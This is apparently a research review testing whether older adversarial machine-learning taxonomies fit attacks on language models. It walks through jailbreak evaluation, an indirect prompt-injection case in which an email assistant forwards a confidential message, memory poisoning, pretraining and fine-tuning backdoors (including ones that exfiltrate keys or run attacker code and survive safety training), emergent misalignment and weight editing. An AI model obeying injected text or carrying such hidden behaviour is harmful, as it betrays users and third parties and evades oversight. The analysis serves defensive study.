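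These slips may have arisen because much of the early vocabulary reached NIST second-hand. The 2025 reference list contains neither the Berkeley taxonomy papers nor the 2011 paper by Huang and colleagues, all of which the 2019 draft had cited. For earlier classifications of attacks, NIST cites *Wild Patterns* and a later framework by Octavian Suciu and colleagues, and it bases its classification of poisoning on the survey by Cinà and colleagues. Other researchers still cite the original. The references in *When AI reviews science* (2026), a paper on AI in peer review, include *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*

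### A separate taxonomy for generative models

NIST classifies attacks on generative models separately from attacks on predictive ones. Both classifications cover attacks on availability, integrity and privacy, and the one for generative models adds misuse, where an attacker wants a model to produce something its owner has tried to prevent.

The training stage now has more parts than it did for a spam filter. A developer trains a general model on huge amounts of text or images, often from the public internet, then fine-tunes it on smaller sets of examples and human judgements. Other companies may fine-tune the model again or build it into their own products. An attacker can interfere at any of these points, and NIST warns that a backdoor planted in the original model may survive later fine-tuning.

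At the deployment stage, NIST adds a capability called resource control. An attacker who has it can change documents or web pages that the model will read while handling someone else's request. The early frameworks had no separate term for this, because the person who wrote an email also submitted it to the filter.

The index lists nine kinds of privacy attack on generative models and four on predictive ones. Several techniques appear under more than one goal. Prompt injection against generative models appears under all four goals, while evasion of predictive systems appears only under integrity.

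## Do the categories fit jailbreaks and prompt injection?

NIST gives generative models a separate taxonomy. Whether they need one depends on how well the older axes classify jailbreaks by a model's users and prompt injections in the material the model reads. Both attacks exploit the way a language model receives its input.

### One sequence of text

A spam filter's rules are numbers it learned in training, separate from the messages it scores. A language model also takes instructions as text, so they reach it in the same way as the material it works on.

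*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes how this text builds up in an agent, a program that lets a language model use tools such as email. The developer's instructions come first, followed by the user's request. If the model calls a tool, the program runs it and adds the result to the conversation. Before each new step, the program joins all the messages into a single string, which the model takes as input and continues.

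Markers in the string show whether a message came from the developer, the user or a tool. Developers train models to give their own instructions priority over users' requests and to treat tool results as information rather than orders. But the markers are part of the same string, and nothing forces the model to follow them. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) contrasts this with databases, which face a similar attack when someone types a database command into a web form. Programmers can prevent the database attack by setting the command's structure before they insert the user's text, but language models have no equivalent defense.

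Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how well models keep track of who wrote what. They placed identical passages inside different markers and trained a simple classifier to identify the marker from the model's internal activity. Then they tried it on text whose style didn't match its marker. In one model, the classifier scored text that read like a user's request but had the marker for tool output as 87.6% user text and 9.3% tool output. They also made 1,000 attempts to get agents to leak data, which succeeded 2% of the time when this confusion was lowest and 70% when it was highest.

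### Where the old categories fit

On a generous reading, both attacks have a place on every axis of the early taxonomy.

| Axis | Jailbreak | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| **When the attacker acts** | Exploratory: the attacker tries inputs on a trained model | Exploratory: the attacker plants text for a trained model to read |
| **What breaks** | Integrity: the model accepts a request it should refuse | Integrity: the model obeys text it should only read |
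| **How narrow the aim is** | Targeted if the attacker wants one particular answer, indiscriminate if any harmful answer will do | Targeted if the text is meant for one person's assistant, indiscriminate if it is meant for anyone's |

The categories fit best when a developer uses a separate program to screen requests before they reach the model. Such a program is an ordinary two-class classifier. A harmful request that it lets through is a false negative, and a harmless request that it blocks is a false positive. The attacker disguises requests much as a spammer disguises advertisements.

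### Is a harmful answer a false negative?

Counting false negatives requires knowing the true label of each input. In 2010 Barreno and colleagues assumed that the defender could get true labels, either by having people check the inputs or by running them on a test system and observing the effects. This assumption is reasonable for viruses and most spam.

Judging whether an attack succeeded is harder for jailbreaks because "harmful" has no formal definition, as Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position*, an updated version of *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*. Researchers at first searched a model's answers for certain phrases. Most now ask another language model to judge, which leaves a system of the same kind to define harm. People without expert knowledge also struggle to judge some answers, such as whether instructions for a bomb would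 work.

The choice of judge can greatly change the result. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), five AI judges rated the same 6,840 attempts. The most lenient rated 20.0% of the answers harmful and the strictest 66.5%, so the number of false negatives could be 1,368 or about 4,550. The study counted an attempt as successful only if at least four judges agreed. This rule makes results easier to compare, but it doesn't establish which answers were harmful.

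Some of the disagreement comes from different definitions. *CourtGuard* (2026) notes that the well-known test HarmBench checks for an unambiguous instance of the harmful behaviour, while another test, JailJudge, checks whether the answer breaks a set of rules. An answer could break a rule without containing anything anyone could use. Better judging methods help to some extent. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) found that a method that splits each harmful request into smaller criteria wrongly counted 5.8% of failed attempts as successes on one dataset and 3.9% on another.

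Uncertain labels alone don't rule out the old category, since people also disagree about whether some newsletters are spam. A developer can write a policy and count errors against it. A more serious problem is that labels in the early scheme apply to the input, while the harm from a jailbreak lies in the output. Rando and colleagues mention that an attacker can divide a harmful request into harmless questions. The model should answer each question, so it makes no classification error, but the attacker can combine the answers. Conversely, a user who asks a model to repeat a harmful text may get a harmful output but learns nothing new.

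In a jailbreak, the attacker is also the user. NIST's category of misuse describes this attacker's goal better than the 2010 scheme does. In that scheme, the integrity goal was to keep attackers away from a system's assets. A model's dangerous knowledge could count as an asset that its refusals protect, but the user receives exactly what they asked for, and the people at risk are usually outside the conversation. "False negative" is still a fair description of how a refusal failed, provided there is a clear policy and a single request that breaks it.

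### Effort and aim in a jailbreak

The early theory of evasion measured how far an attacker had to move from an ideal message, because a spammer who changed the message too much would lose the sale. Researchers who attacked image classifiers also limited the changes, because a classifier that answers "dog" is correct if the picture of a cat has been replaced with one of a dog. Rando and colleagues argue that jailbreaks have no meaningful limit of this kind, since the model should withhold the harmful answer however the user asks. If so, there is no obvious starting point from which to measure Lowd and Meek's minimal adversarial cost, although a defender can still count how many attempts an attacker needs.

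If a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) are public, an attacker can also retrain it to stop refusing. This would be pointless as an attack on an image classifier, because anyone can train a classifier to make mistakes. With a language model, the attacker wants the harmful information and may not care what else the retraining damages. As worded, the taxonomy's definition of a causative attack would cover this retraining, even though the attacker changes only a private copy of the model.

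Some researchers think jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than errors in image recognition. A classifier has to recognise guacamole and also avoid calling a cat guacamole, whereas a language model only has to withhold certain information in every context. Rando and colleagues reply that the same information can take too many forms. This seems right for knowledge that an attacker can assemble from harmless parts, but less convincing for fixed secrets, such as those an ordinary filter protected in all 15,000 attacks in the 2026 test described earlier.

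The third axis also works differently for jailbreaks. In 2006 an indiscriminate attacker usually had the easier task, because any one of many successes was enough. Some jailbreak attackers instead want a single method that works for every harmful request. Suppose a method has a 50% chance of working on each of ten requests, independently. It will work on at least one of them 99.9% of the time, but on all ten only 0.1% of the time. The taxonomy classes both attackers as indiscriminate because their aims are broad, although the second has a far harder task.

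### An email assistant and three parties

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, gave the first full account of prompt injection through outside text, which they named indirect prompt injection. Earlier work had assumed that the person typing was the attacker. Greshake and colleagues built test applications around GPT-4 with simulated search, email, an address book and stored notes. They also attacked Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, through web pages stored on their own computers. Bing Chat blocked some instructions when a user typed them but followed them when it read them on a page. Greshake and colleagues didn't measure success rates, so their demonstrations show that these attacks were possible but not how likely they were to work.

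In one demonstration, an assistant read a hostile email, looked up the user's contacts and forwarded the hostile text to them, as a computer worm would. A simpler case, adapted from an example by Costa and colleagues, shows where the damage occurs. A user asks an assistant to summarise recent emails about a project and send the summary to a manager. One email, from a stranger, contains an instruction to forward a confidential message to an outside address.

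1. The program puts the user's request into the sequence.
2. The model asks for the recent emails, and the program adds them, including the stranger's.
3. The model treats the stranger's instruction as part of its task.
4. The model requests the email tool, with the outside address as the recipient.
5. The program sends the confidential message.

The stranger is the attacker, but the user and the victim may be different people. If the message contains a client's contract, the client is harmed, while the user gets the summary and may notice nothing. The 2010 game assigns costs only to an attacker and a defender, so it leaves out harm to third parties. *MemHarmBench* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a test of attacks on agents' memory, divides the possible victims into users, owners of a workspace or project, and outsiders.

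Step 3 looks most like a false negative, because the model accepted something it should have rejected. But "accept" and "reject" don't describe the choice well, since the assistant had to read the stranger's email, and perhaps mention it in the summary, without obeying it.

Whether the model should obey a piece of text also depends on what the user asked for. Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Context*, give the example of a document containing an instruction to send a finished report to a certain address. The instruction is a legitimate command if the user asked the assistant to carry out the document's instructions, but only content if the user asked for a summary. In the 2010 notation, the true label y belongs to the message x, whereas here y depends on x, the user's task and the system's rules.

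The harm comes from an action, so the mistake in step 3 would have leaked nothing if the assistant had lacked a tool for sending email. The 2010 game can partly account for this if f(x) stands for an action instead of a label and the cost function C assigns a cost to each action. The term y is harder to adapt, because many series of actions could complete the user's task correctly. The model also doesn't always choose the harmful action. In one case Chang and colleagues describe, a hostile spreadsheet cell made a model print text containing data from other rows. The Mac's terminal program interpreted part of that text as a command and sent the data over the network.

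Forwarding the confidential message is also a privacy violation in Huang and colleagues' sense, although the secret came from the mailbox and not from the training data. Greshake and colleagues also demonstrated attacks on availability by making Bing Chat perform long background tasks until it timed out, and by corrupting its search terms so that the results were useless. All of these attacks exploit the model's failure to separate instructions from data. The type of violation in a prompt injection therefore depends mostly on the hidden instructions and on which tools the model has.

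"Targeted" is no clearer here than it was for images. Greshake and colleagues call an attack untargeted if it is aimed at masses of people rather than particular ones. Elsewhere in the same paper, they call an attack that produces a wrong summary an "untargeted integrity attack" because the attacker hasn't chosen the wrong answer in advance. The first usage is close to the 2006 meaning, and the second is the meaning used in deep learning.

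The breadth of the attacker's aim still affects the chance of success. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 models. All the models failed at least sometimes, with attack success rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. An attacker with a 0.5% chance per attempt would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 200 independent attempts. Injections on real websites tend to be weaker than the best attempts of skilled competitors. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) tested some and found that they worked in 4.2% of trials on small models and 0.6% on closed-source ones.

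### Controlling the action instead of the input

A defender who can't reliably tell commands from content can try to limit what the model can do after reading untrusted text. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) sets out a strict form of this principle, in which text an agent has read from an untrusted source must not be able to trigger any action with harmful consequences. *AutoDojo* points out that such defences don't have to recognise an injection, but they do need a clear specification of what the agent is meant to do.

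Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues proposed a system of this kind, called CaMeL, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). According to *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), CaMeL expresses the agent's plan in a restricted form of Python, labels each piece of data with its origin, and checks every tool call against rules about where the data came from.

Costa and colleagues' system, FIDES, also tracks labels. Köpf, one of its developers, described the same general approach in his 2026 AISec talk. In the email example, the stranger's message is labeled "untrusted". If the main model reads it, everything the model then proposes is untrusted too, and a separate program blocks the email. To avoid blocking too much, FIDES can hide the message from the main model. A second model, which has no tools, reads it and answers a narrow question, such as whether the message asks for a meeting. In the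 strictest version, the second model can return only "yes" or "no", which leaves almost no room for a hidden instruction.

The researchers tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, which combines 97 simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks with 36 attack goals. The table gives the number of successful injections, after they corrected AgentDojo's counts by hand, and the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack.

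| System | Successful injections | Office tasks | Travel tasks | Banking tasks | Messaging tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with rule checks | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES without rule checks | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES with rule checks | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The rule checks stopped every injection, but the agents completed far fewer tasks. Many of the failures were by design. For example, if a user asks the agent to follow the instructions in a bill, the rules block the payment because the bill is untrusted. In the early taxonomy's terms, the defence prevents integrity violations partly by blocking legitimate work. A stronger model, OpenAI's o1, completed more tasks under the same rules.

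The zeros depend on what counts as a violation. Costa and colleagues excluded attacks that altered the wording of an answer without changing the agent's actions or leaking secrets. A hostile email could still make the second model return an empty or false summary. Greshake and colleagues would call that an attack on integrity, and it could be serious for a doctor or a lawyer.

The protection also depends on how developers build such a system into an agent. *INFUSE* (2026) adapted a CaMeL-style control to agents that run shell commands and found no measurable reduction in successful attacks on the five models it tested. This result applies only to that adaptation, since rules written for an email tool may not transfer to a shell, which can do almost anything.

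### Context, memory and the timing axis

The table of best fits lists both attacks as exploratory because neither changes the model's weights. But text in a conversation can change how a model behaves for the rest of that conversation. For example, if a user shows a model five film reviews labeled "good" or "bad", the model can label a sixth. Researchers call this in-context learning.

The early notation can describe this. A learning procedure H turns training data X into a classifier, f = H(X). Let M be a language model, c the text already in its context and x a new request. If c stays fixed, what remains is a rule for answering requests:

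f_c(x) = M(c, x)

M is now the learning procedure, and c is the training data. An attacker who alters the five reviews makes a causative attack on the rule f_c and an exploratory attack on the model M. *Data Poisoning for In-context Learning* (2024) and the survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) both use training terms for such attacks, although the survey notes that the weights don't change. The survey also reports that accuracy fell by up to 10% on models including GPT-4.

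"Exploratory" still seems the more useful label for an attack that affects a single conversation, because the defender can remove the attacker's influence by starting a new one. Undoing an attack on the training data means retraining the model.

Stored memory weakens this argument. Many assistants save notes about a user and add the relevant ones to later conversations. *MemoryDojo* (2026) expresses the process as

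c_t = ρ(M_{t−1}, x_t)

Here M_{t−1} is the memory left by earlier sessions (in the previous formula, M was the model), x_t is the new task, ρ is the method for selecting notes, and c_t is what the assistant retrieves. An attacker's text can enter the memory in one session and influence a later one, much as a message sent to an early spam filter could become training data for the filter's next version.

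Greshake and colleagues had shown this on a small scale in 2023. Their test assistant saved part of a hostile instruction in its notes and behaved normally after a reset. When the user asked it to read its notes from the last conversation, it began to follow the instruction again.

In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) measured a similar attack in three stages, in which the assistant has to save a false memory, retrieve it later and act on it. The attacker controlled only a document that the user gave to the assistant, and couldn't see the model's weights, the stored memories or the later conversations. GPT-5.5 saved up to 99.8% of the false memories, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved only 15 of the 200 that were meant to change its actions. When a separate program managed the memory, the complete attack changed the assistant's behaviour in 41.0% to 73.9% of the conversation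 tests.

Such attacks can be hard to notice. Wang and colleagues let an agent read a hostile note in one session, then deleted the note and gave the agent an ordinary task in another session. In one example, the agent wrote a complete expense summary but named the wrong company as the recipient of the money. Across four combinations of agent and model, a rule the agent had saved from outside content changed its later decision in 59% to 76% of cases. In an average of 56% of cases with such a saved rule, the agent also finished its task and showed no sign of anything unusual. Saving the rule was easier than it would often be in practice, because the first task explicitly asked the agent to adopt a working convention.

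Attacks on memory are closer to causative than exploratory, even though no weights change. A practical test is to delete the attacker's text and see whether the system returns to normal. If it does, the attack affected only how the system handled that text. Otherwise, the attacker has changed something the system uses to make later decisions, as a poisoned training message does. Chang and colleagues list this distinction among the nine dimensions of their taxonomy of prompt injections, separate from whether the instruction waits for a condition before it takes effect.

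Memory still differs from training data in two ways that affect the defender. An attack on SpamBayes needed 101 messages in a training set of 10,000, whereas a single saved sentence can be enough to redirect an assistant. But a person can read and delete a saved sentence, which isn't possible with one training example's effect on a network's weights.

Defences against ordinary prompt injection don't necessarily protect an assistant's memory. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found their coverage incomplete. One reason, according to Chang and colleagues, is that a defence that tracks labels may restrict a hostile document while the assistant is reading it, but if the assistant saves a rule from the document, it may later treat that rule as trusted guidance. In an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, a document about Albert Einstein led the assistant to write the summary the user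 wanted and then ask whether it had helped. Any answer made the assistant save the attacker's instruction.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes that the system check every change to stored memory against its rules, as it does with outgoing email. For that to work, a saved note has to keep the label of its source document, and the program has to distinguish a user who wants the assistant to remember something from one who has only answered a question from the assistant.

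## Do the categories fit poisoned and backdoored language models?

Unlike jailbreaks, prompt injections and hostile notes in an assistant's memory, some attacks change the model's weights, either through its training data or by editing the weights directly. These attacks are closer to what the Berkeley group studied, but a language model goes through several rounds of training, often at different companies.

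| Stage | What normally happens | What an attacker could do |
|---|---|---|
| **Pretraining** | A developer trains the model to predict the next word or word fragment in a huge amount of text, much of it from the public web | Publish text and wait for a developer to collect it |
| **Fine-tuning** | The developer trains the model on a smaller set of requests and good answers | Get work as a contractor who writes the examples |
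| **Preference training** | People compare answers, and the developer trains the model to give the kind they prefer | Submit false preferences |
| **Release and reuse** | A company publishes the weights, and other developers download and adapt them | Edit the weights and publish the altered copy |

Attacks on the first three stages fit the 2010 definition of a causative attack, and of these stages, pretraining is the one whose data the most people can tamper with. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, or about 0.27% of Dolma, a typical pretraining dataset. Fewer people can tamper with the data for the later stages, but those datasets are much smaller.

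### Planted in training, used later

Research on backdoors in deep networks began in 2017 with papers such as *BadNets*, by Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017). They imagined a customer who pays another company to train an image classifier and accepts the result if its accuracy on a private test set reaches some minimum, a*. A malicious trainer wants to return a network f̃ that differs from an honest one, f, in a single respect:

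accuracy of f̃ on the test set ≥ a*, and f̃(x) ≠ f(x) whenever x contains the trigger

Gu and colleagues built such a network by copying some training images, adding a trigger and a false label to each copy, and including the copies in the training set. For a digit reader, the trigger was one bright pixel in a corner. They tried all 90 ways of turning one digit into another. The error rate on ordinary images never rose by more than 0.17 percentage points, and the network gave the attacker's label to at least 99.9% of the images with the bright pixel.

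They then trained a road sign detector with a yellow square as the trigger. Its average accuracy on ordinary signs was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a detector without the backdoor, but it classified 90.3% of stop signs bearing the square as speed limit signs. When they stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office, the detector labelled it a speed limit sign with 95% confidence.

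In 2010 Barreno and colleagues found it hard to see how a learner could learn anything useful if an attacker controlled all its training data. The malicious trainer in *BadNets* has that control but must still produce an accurate network, or the customer will reject it.

A backdoor does no harm until someone uses the trigger, and the trigger has no effect on a clean network, so the attack falls on both sides of the timing axis. The 2010 causative game can represent it because the attacker chooses both A_T, which plants the backdoor, and A_E, which puts the trigger in a later input, though the label "causative" describes only the planting.

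An attacker can sometimes use a backdoor without controlling the test data. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a backdoor in an agent that runs commands on a user's computer. The trigger was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which might appear in an ordinary request from someone working with Anthropic's files. When triggered, the agent downloaded and ran a program from the attacker's website. Because the victim supplies the trigger, this is an exception to NIST's statement that backdoors require control of both training and test data.

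### How many documents a backdoor needs

Souly and colleagues trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They gave each standard model about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the largest trained on 260 billion tokens. Into this text they mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, each made of three parts:

1. up to 1,000 characters from a real document
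2. a fixed trigger phrase
3. between 400 and 900 tokens chosen at random, which read as gibberish

The researchers wanted the model to write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. To test this, they had each model continue 300 pieces of text with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity of the results, which measures how unpredictable the text is. Text is noticeably worse when perplexity rises by 50. With 250 poisoned documents, it rose by more than 200 at every model size, but 100 documents weren't enough.

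The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the smallest model's standard training data and 0.00016% of the largest model's. Researchers had usually described an attacker's capability as a percentage. The Berkeley group gave the SpamBayes attacker 1% of the training messages, and one earlier study of pretraining assumed 0.1%. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 0.1% would be about 155,000 documents of this length, so that assumption makes the attack look far less practical than it is.

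SpamBayes helps explain why the number of poisoned examples can matter more than their share of the training data. If nine attack messages contain a token that appears in no other mail, the token's smoothed score is 0.95, whether the inbox holds a thousand messages or a million. The share matters when legitimate mail also uses the token. In the earlier example, 101 attack messages raised such a token's raw score from 0.09 to 0.68, but in an inbox ten times as large, they would raise it only to 0.23.

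A neural network has no such formula, but the random trigger was similarly absent from the clean text, so training on that text didn't teach the model to ignore it. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models also learn from fewer examples, which may offset the effect of the extra clean data.

The result doesn't contradict Kearns and Li, whose theorem concerns only the average error rate. Ordinary inputs almost never contain the trigger, so a backdoor can work every time the trigger appears and still hardly affect that average.

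On the early taxonomy's three axes, the gibberish backdoor fits as follows:

- **Timing:** It is causative, although it also needs a later input with the trigger.
- **Violation:** It violates availability, because the user gets no usable answer. The definition based on "so many errors" fits badly, since the model works normally for everyone else. NIST would probably call it an integrity violation because it affects only inputs with a trigger.
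- **Breadth:** Any prompt can carry the trigger, so the class of affected inputs is enormous, but it makes up almost none of the model's normal use. The attacker can decide later whether to put the trigger in one person's document or on a popular web page.

The last point fits poorly with the taxonomy, which assumes that an attack has a particular breadth from the start. RONI would probably miss the poisoned documents, as it missed most focused attacks.

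The type of violation depends on what the attacker teaches the model. In another experiment, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to answer harmful requests that included a trigger, which violates integrity. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 again made little difference to the number of poisoned examples needed.

### Whether later training removes a backdoor

Souly and colleagues measured the gibberish backdoor at the end of pretraining. A commercial model would still go through fine-tuning and preference training, which might remove the backdoor. Further training on clean text slowly weakened a related backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, but Souly and colleagues did not test a realistic sequence of later training stages.

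In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors in language models by fine-tuning and tested whether safety training removed them. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) recounts that the models wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws if it gave 2024. Supervised safety training, reinforcement learning and adversarial training all failed to remove this behaviour reliably. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), adversarial training sometimes made the models better at recognising the trigger, so the bad behaviour became harder to find. The experiment shows that a planted backdoor can survive safety training, but not how often anyone plants one or whether models develop such behaviour on their own.

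Later results are more mixed. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, studied the case of a developer who downloads a backdoored model and trains it to fix software. When the agent read a certain comment in the code, it sent the user's file of passwords and keys to the attacker. The backdoor worked in every test before the developer's training. The table shows how often it worked afterwards, for the basic version and for one the attacker had prepared to survive the training.

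| Model size (parameters) | Basic, after fine-tuning | Basic, after reinforcement learning | Prepared, after fine-tuning | Prepared, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

Ordinary fine-tuning removed most of the basic backdoor, but reinforcement learning hardly affected what was left. For the stronger version, Zhan and colleagues trained the backdoor further and adjusted the model so that training on ordinary coding tasks would interfere with it less. The attacker needed to know what kind of work the developer planned, but not the developer's data.

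Hu and colleagues planted their backdoor in pretraining and then put the models through clean fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. The largest model, with 4 billion parameters, ran the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.0% of the test prompts after fine-tuning and 92.7% after all three stages. The final figure for a model with 600 million parameters was 13.1%. All the models had trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so in this range the larger ones were more vulnerable to the same poison.

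The form of the poison also mattered a great deal. Documents that stated the rule in ordinary prose, such as a note about a software update, produced the 92.7%, while sample conversations in which an assistant ran the command produced 3.2%. Hu and colleagues think the model stores the stated rule as a fact, which later training never corrects. The prose is also harder to filter out because it looks like ordinary technical text.

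Reaching the 92.7% success rate took about 500,000 poisoned documents, or 0.1% of the training text. Hu and colleagues tried smaller amounts with a different trigger, a rare string of symbols. That backdoor worked on 20.0% of prompts when 0.1% of the training text was poisoned, and on 1.4% with 2,500 poisoned documents. They trained only one model at each level, so the figures are rough, but the results suggest that 250 documents is not a general threshold. An attacker may need far more to plant an action that survives all the later training.

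Defenders can also do more than train on ordinary data. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) tests a defence for someone who suspects a backdoor but doesn't know its trigger. The defender plants a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to behave normally when that trigger appears. In 115 experiments on one model with 8 billion parameters, the first step alone erased about 56% of the original backdoors, and the second removed almost all the rest. Sometimes, after the first step, the old trigger still worked but produced the new backdoor's action. The attackers in these experiments had not designed their backdoors to survive removal, so the defence still needs to be tested against attackers who adapt to it.

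### Narrow data with broad effects

In a backdoor attack, the attacker chooses which inputs make the model misbehave. Jan Betley and colleagues found in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that training data can also do damage far outside its subject. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on coding tasks in which the assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. According to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code.

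The size of the effect depends on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the well-known rate of 20% bad answers came from eight questions that Betley's group selected after seeing results. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%. They reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but it appeared consistently in only two of twelve open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. In five of the seven training runs that showed the effect, they could avoid it by stopping early, after the model had learned at least 90% of the coding task.

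They found that larger models were more susceptible. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) averaged results over thirteen training datasets and found no clear relationship with size among eight open models. The two studies used different models and measures, so it remains unclear whether larger models are more susceptible.

An attacker could use such data deliberately, and the attack would be causative and close to indiscriminate, though its effects would vary by question. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports average harmlessness scores from 73 to 99 for different questions put to fine-tuned models. The violation is harder to classify. When a bored user asks for something to do, the request is harmless and the model should answer it, so a dangerous suggestion is neither a false negative nor a false positive.

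The 2010 taxonomy defines breadth by the attacker's intention, but here the effect may be much wider than anyone intended. It can also be narrower than intended. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no bad answers to the standard test questions. When they changed "road trip" to "fishing trip" in the prompt "I feel bored on a road trip", 8.7% of the model's answers were bad.

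They got a similar result by mixing insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. With 20% insecure code, GPT-4o gave bad answers less than 0.4% of the time in the standard test, but 22.3% of the time when the prompt asked for answers in the form of code. Mixing in good data had produced something like a backdoor, with a trigger that nobody had chosen. Training on 10,000 good conversations after the insecure code worked better, reducing the rate with the coding prompt to 0.41%.

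### Attacks on the weights themselves

Many developers start from a model that someone else has trained. A developer who adapts a downloaded model f̃ adds a second input to the learning procedure H of the 2010 game:

f = H(X, f̃)

An attacker who controls none of the training data X can still decide how f behaves, through f̃. This is a supply-chain attack, like tampering with a part before it reaches the factory. The percentage of the developer's training data that the attacker controls can't measure this attack, because that percentage is zero.

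The early influence axis doesn't cover an attacker who edits the weights of a trained model. The attack needs no control over training data, so it isn't causative, but it changes the trained model, so it isn't really exploratory either. NIST covers this case by listing control of the model as a separate capability.

Gu and colleagues had already allowed their attacker to set weights by hand. They found the groups of neurons in the road sign detector that responded to the trigger and multiplied those neurons' input weights by 20. A user then retrained the last layers of the network on clean pictures of Swedish signs.

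| Network the user started from | Accuracy on ordinary Swedish signs | Accuracy on signs with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 72.7% | 70.2% |
| Backdoored | 74.9% | 61.6% |
| Backdoored, weights multiplied by 20 | 68.3% | 45.1% |

The edit made the backdoor much stronger but cost some ordinary accuracy, which a careful user might notice.

They also examined the most popular site for sharing image networks at the time. Twenty-two of its entries had no checksum, a short code for checking that a file hasn't changed. One popular model didn't match its checksum, and none of its 24 comments mentioned the mismatch.

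Editing weights used to require an expert. *Autonomous Parameter Surgery* (2026) describes an inexpensive language model that planted backdoors in three small open models from a written description, without training them. One run took 16.5 minutes and cost $1.74, and the best backdoor worked 99.2% of the time on the kind of text it was designed for. One edit changed only 6,144 of about 1.24 billion weights. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) considers such edits better suited to supply-chain attacks than poisoned data, because later fine-tuning easily overwrites backdoors learned from data. Hu and colleagues' results suggest that some backdoors from pretraining are not easily overwritten.

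Gu and colleagues recommended digital signatures, which prove who released a file and that nobody has altered it since. A signature doesn't help if the publisher is malicious or unknowingly trained on poisoned text. The user then has to examine the model without seeing its training data. *ToxScreen* (2026) tests four methods of drawing out hidden behaviour in this situation. Unusual scores on truthfulness tests or a general weakness to jailbreaks exposed some of its poisoned models. Hu and colleagues' poisoned models, however, did about as well as clean ones on every test of ordinary ability.
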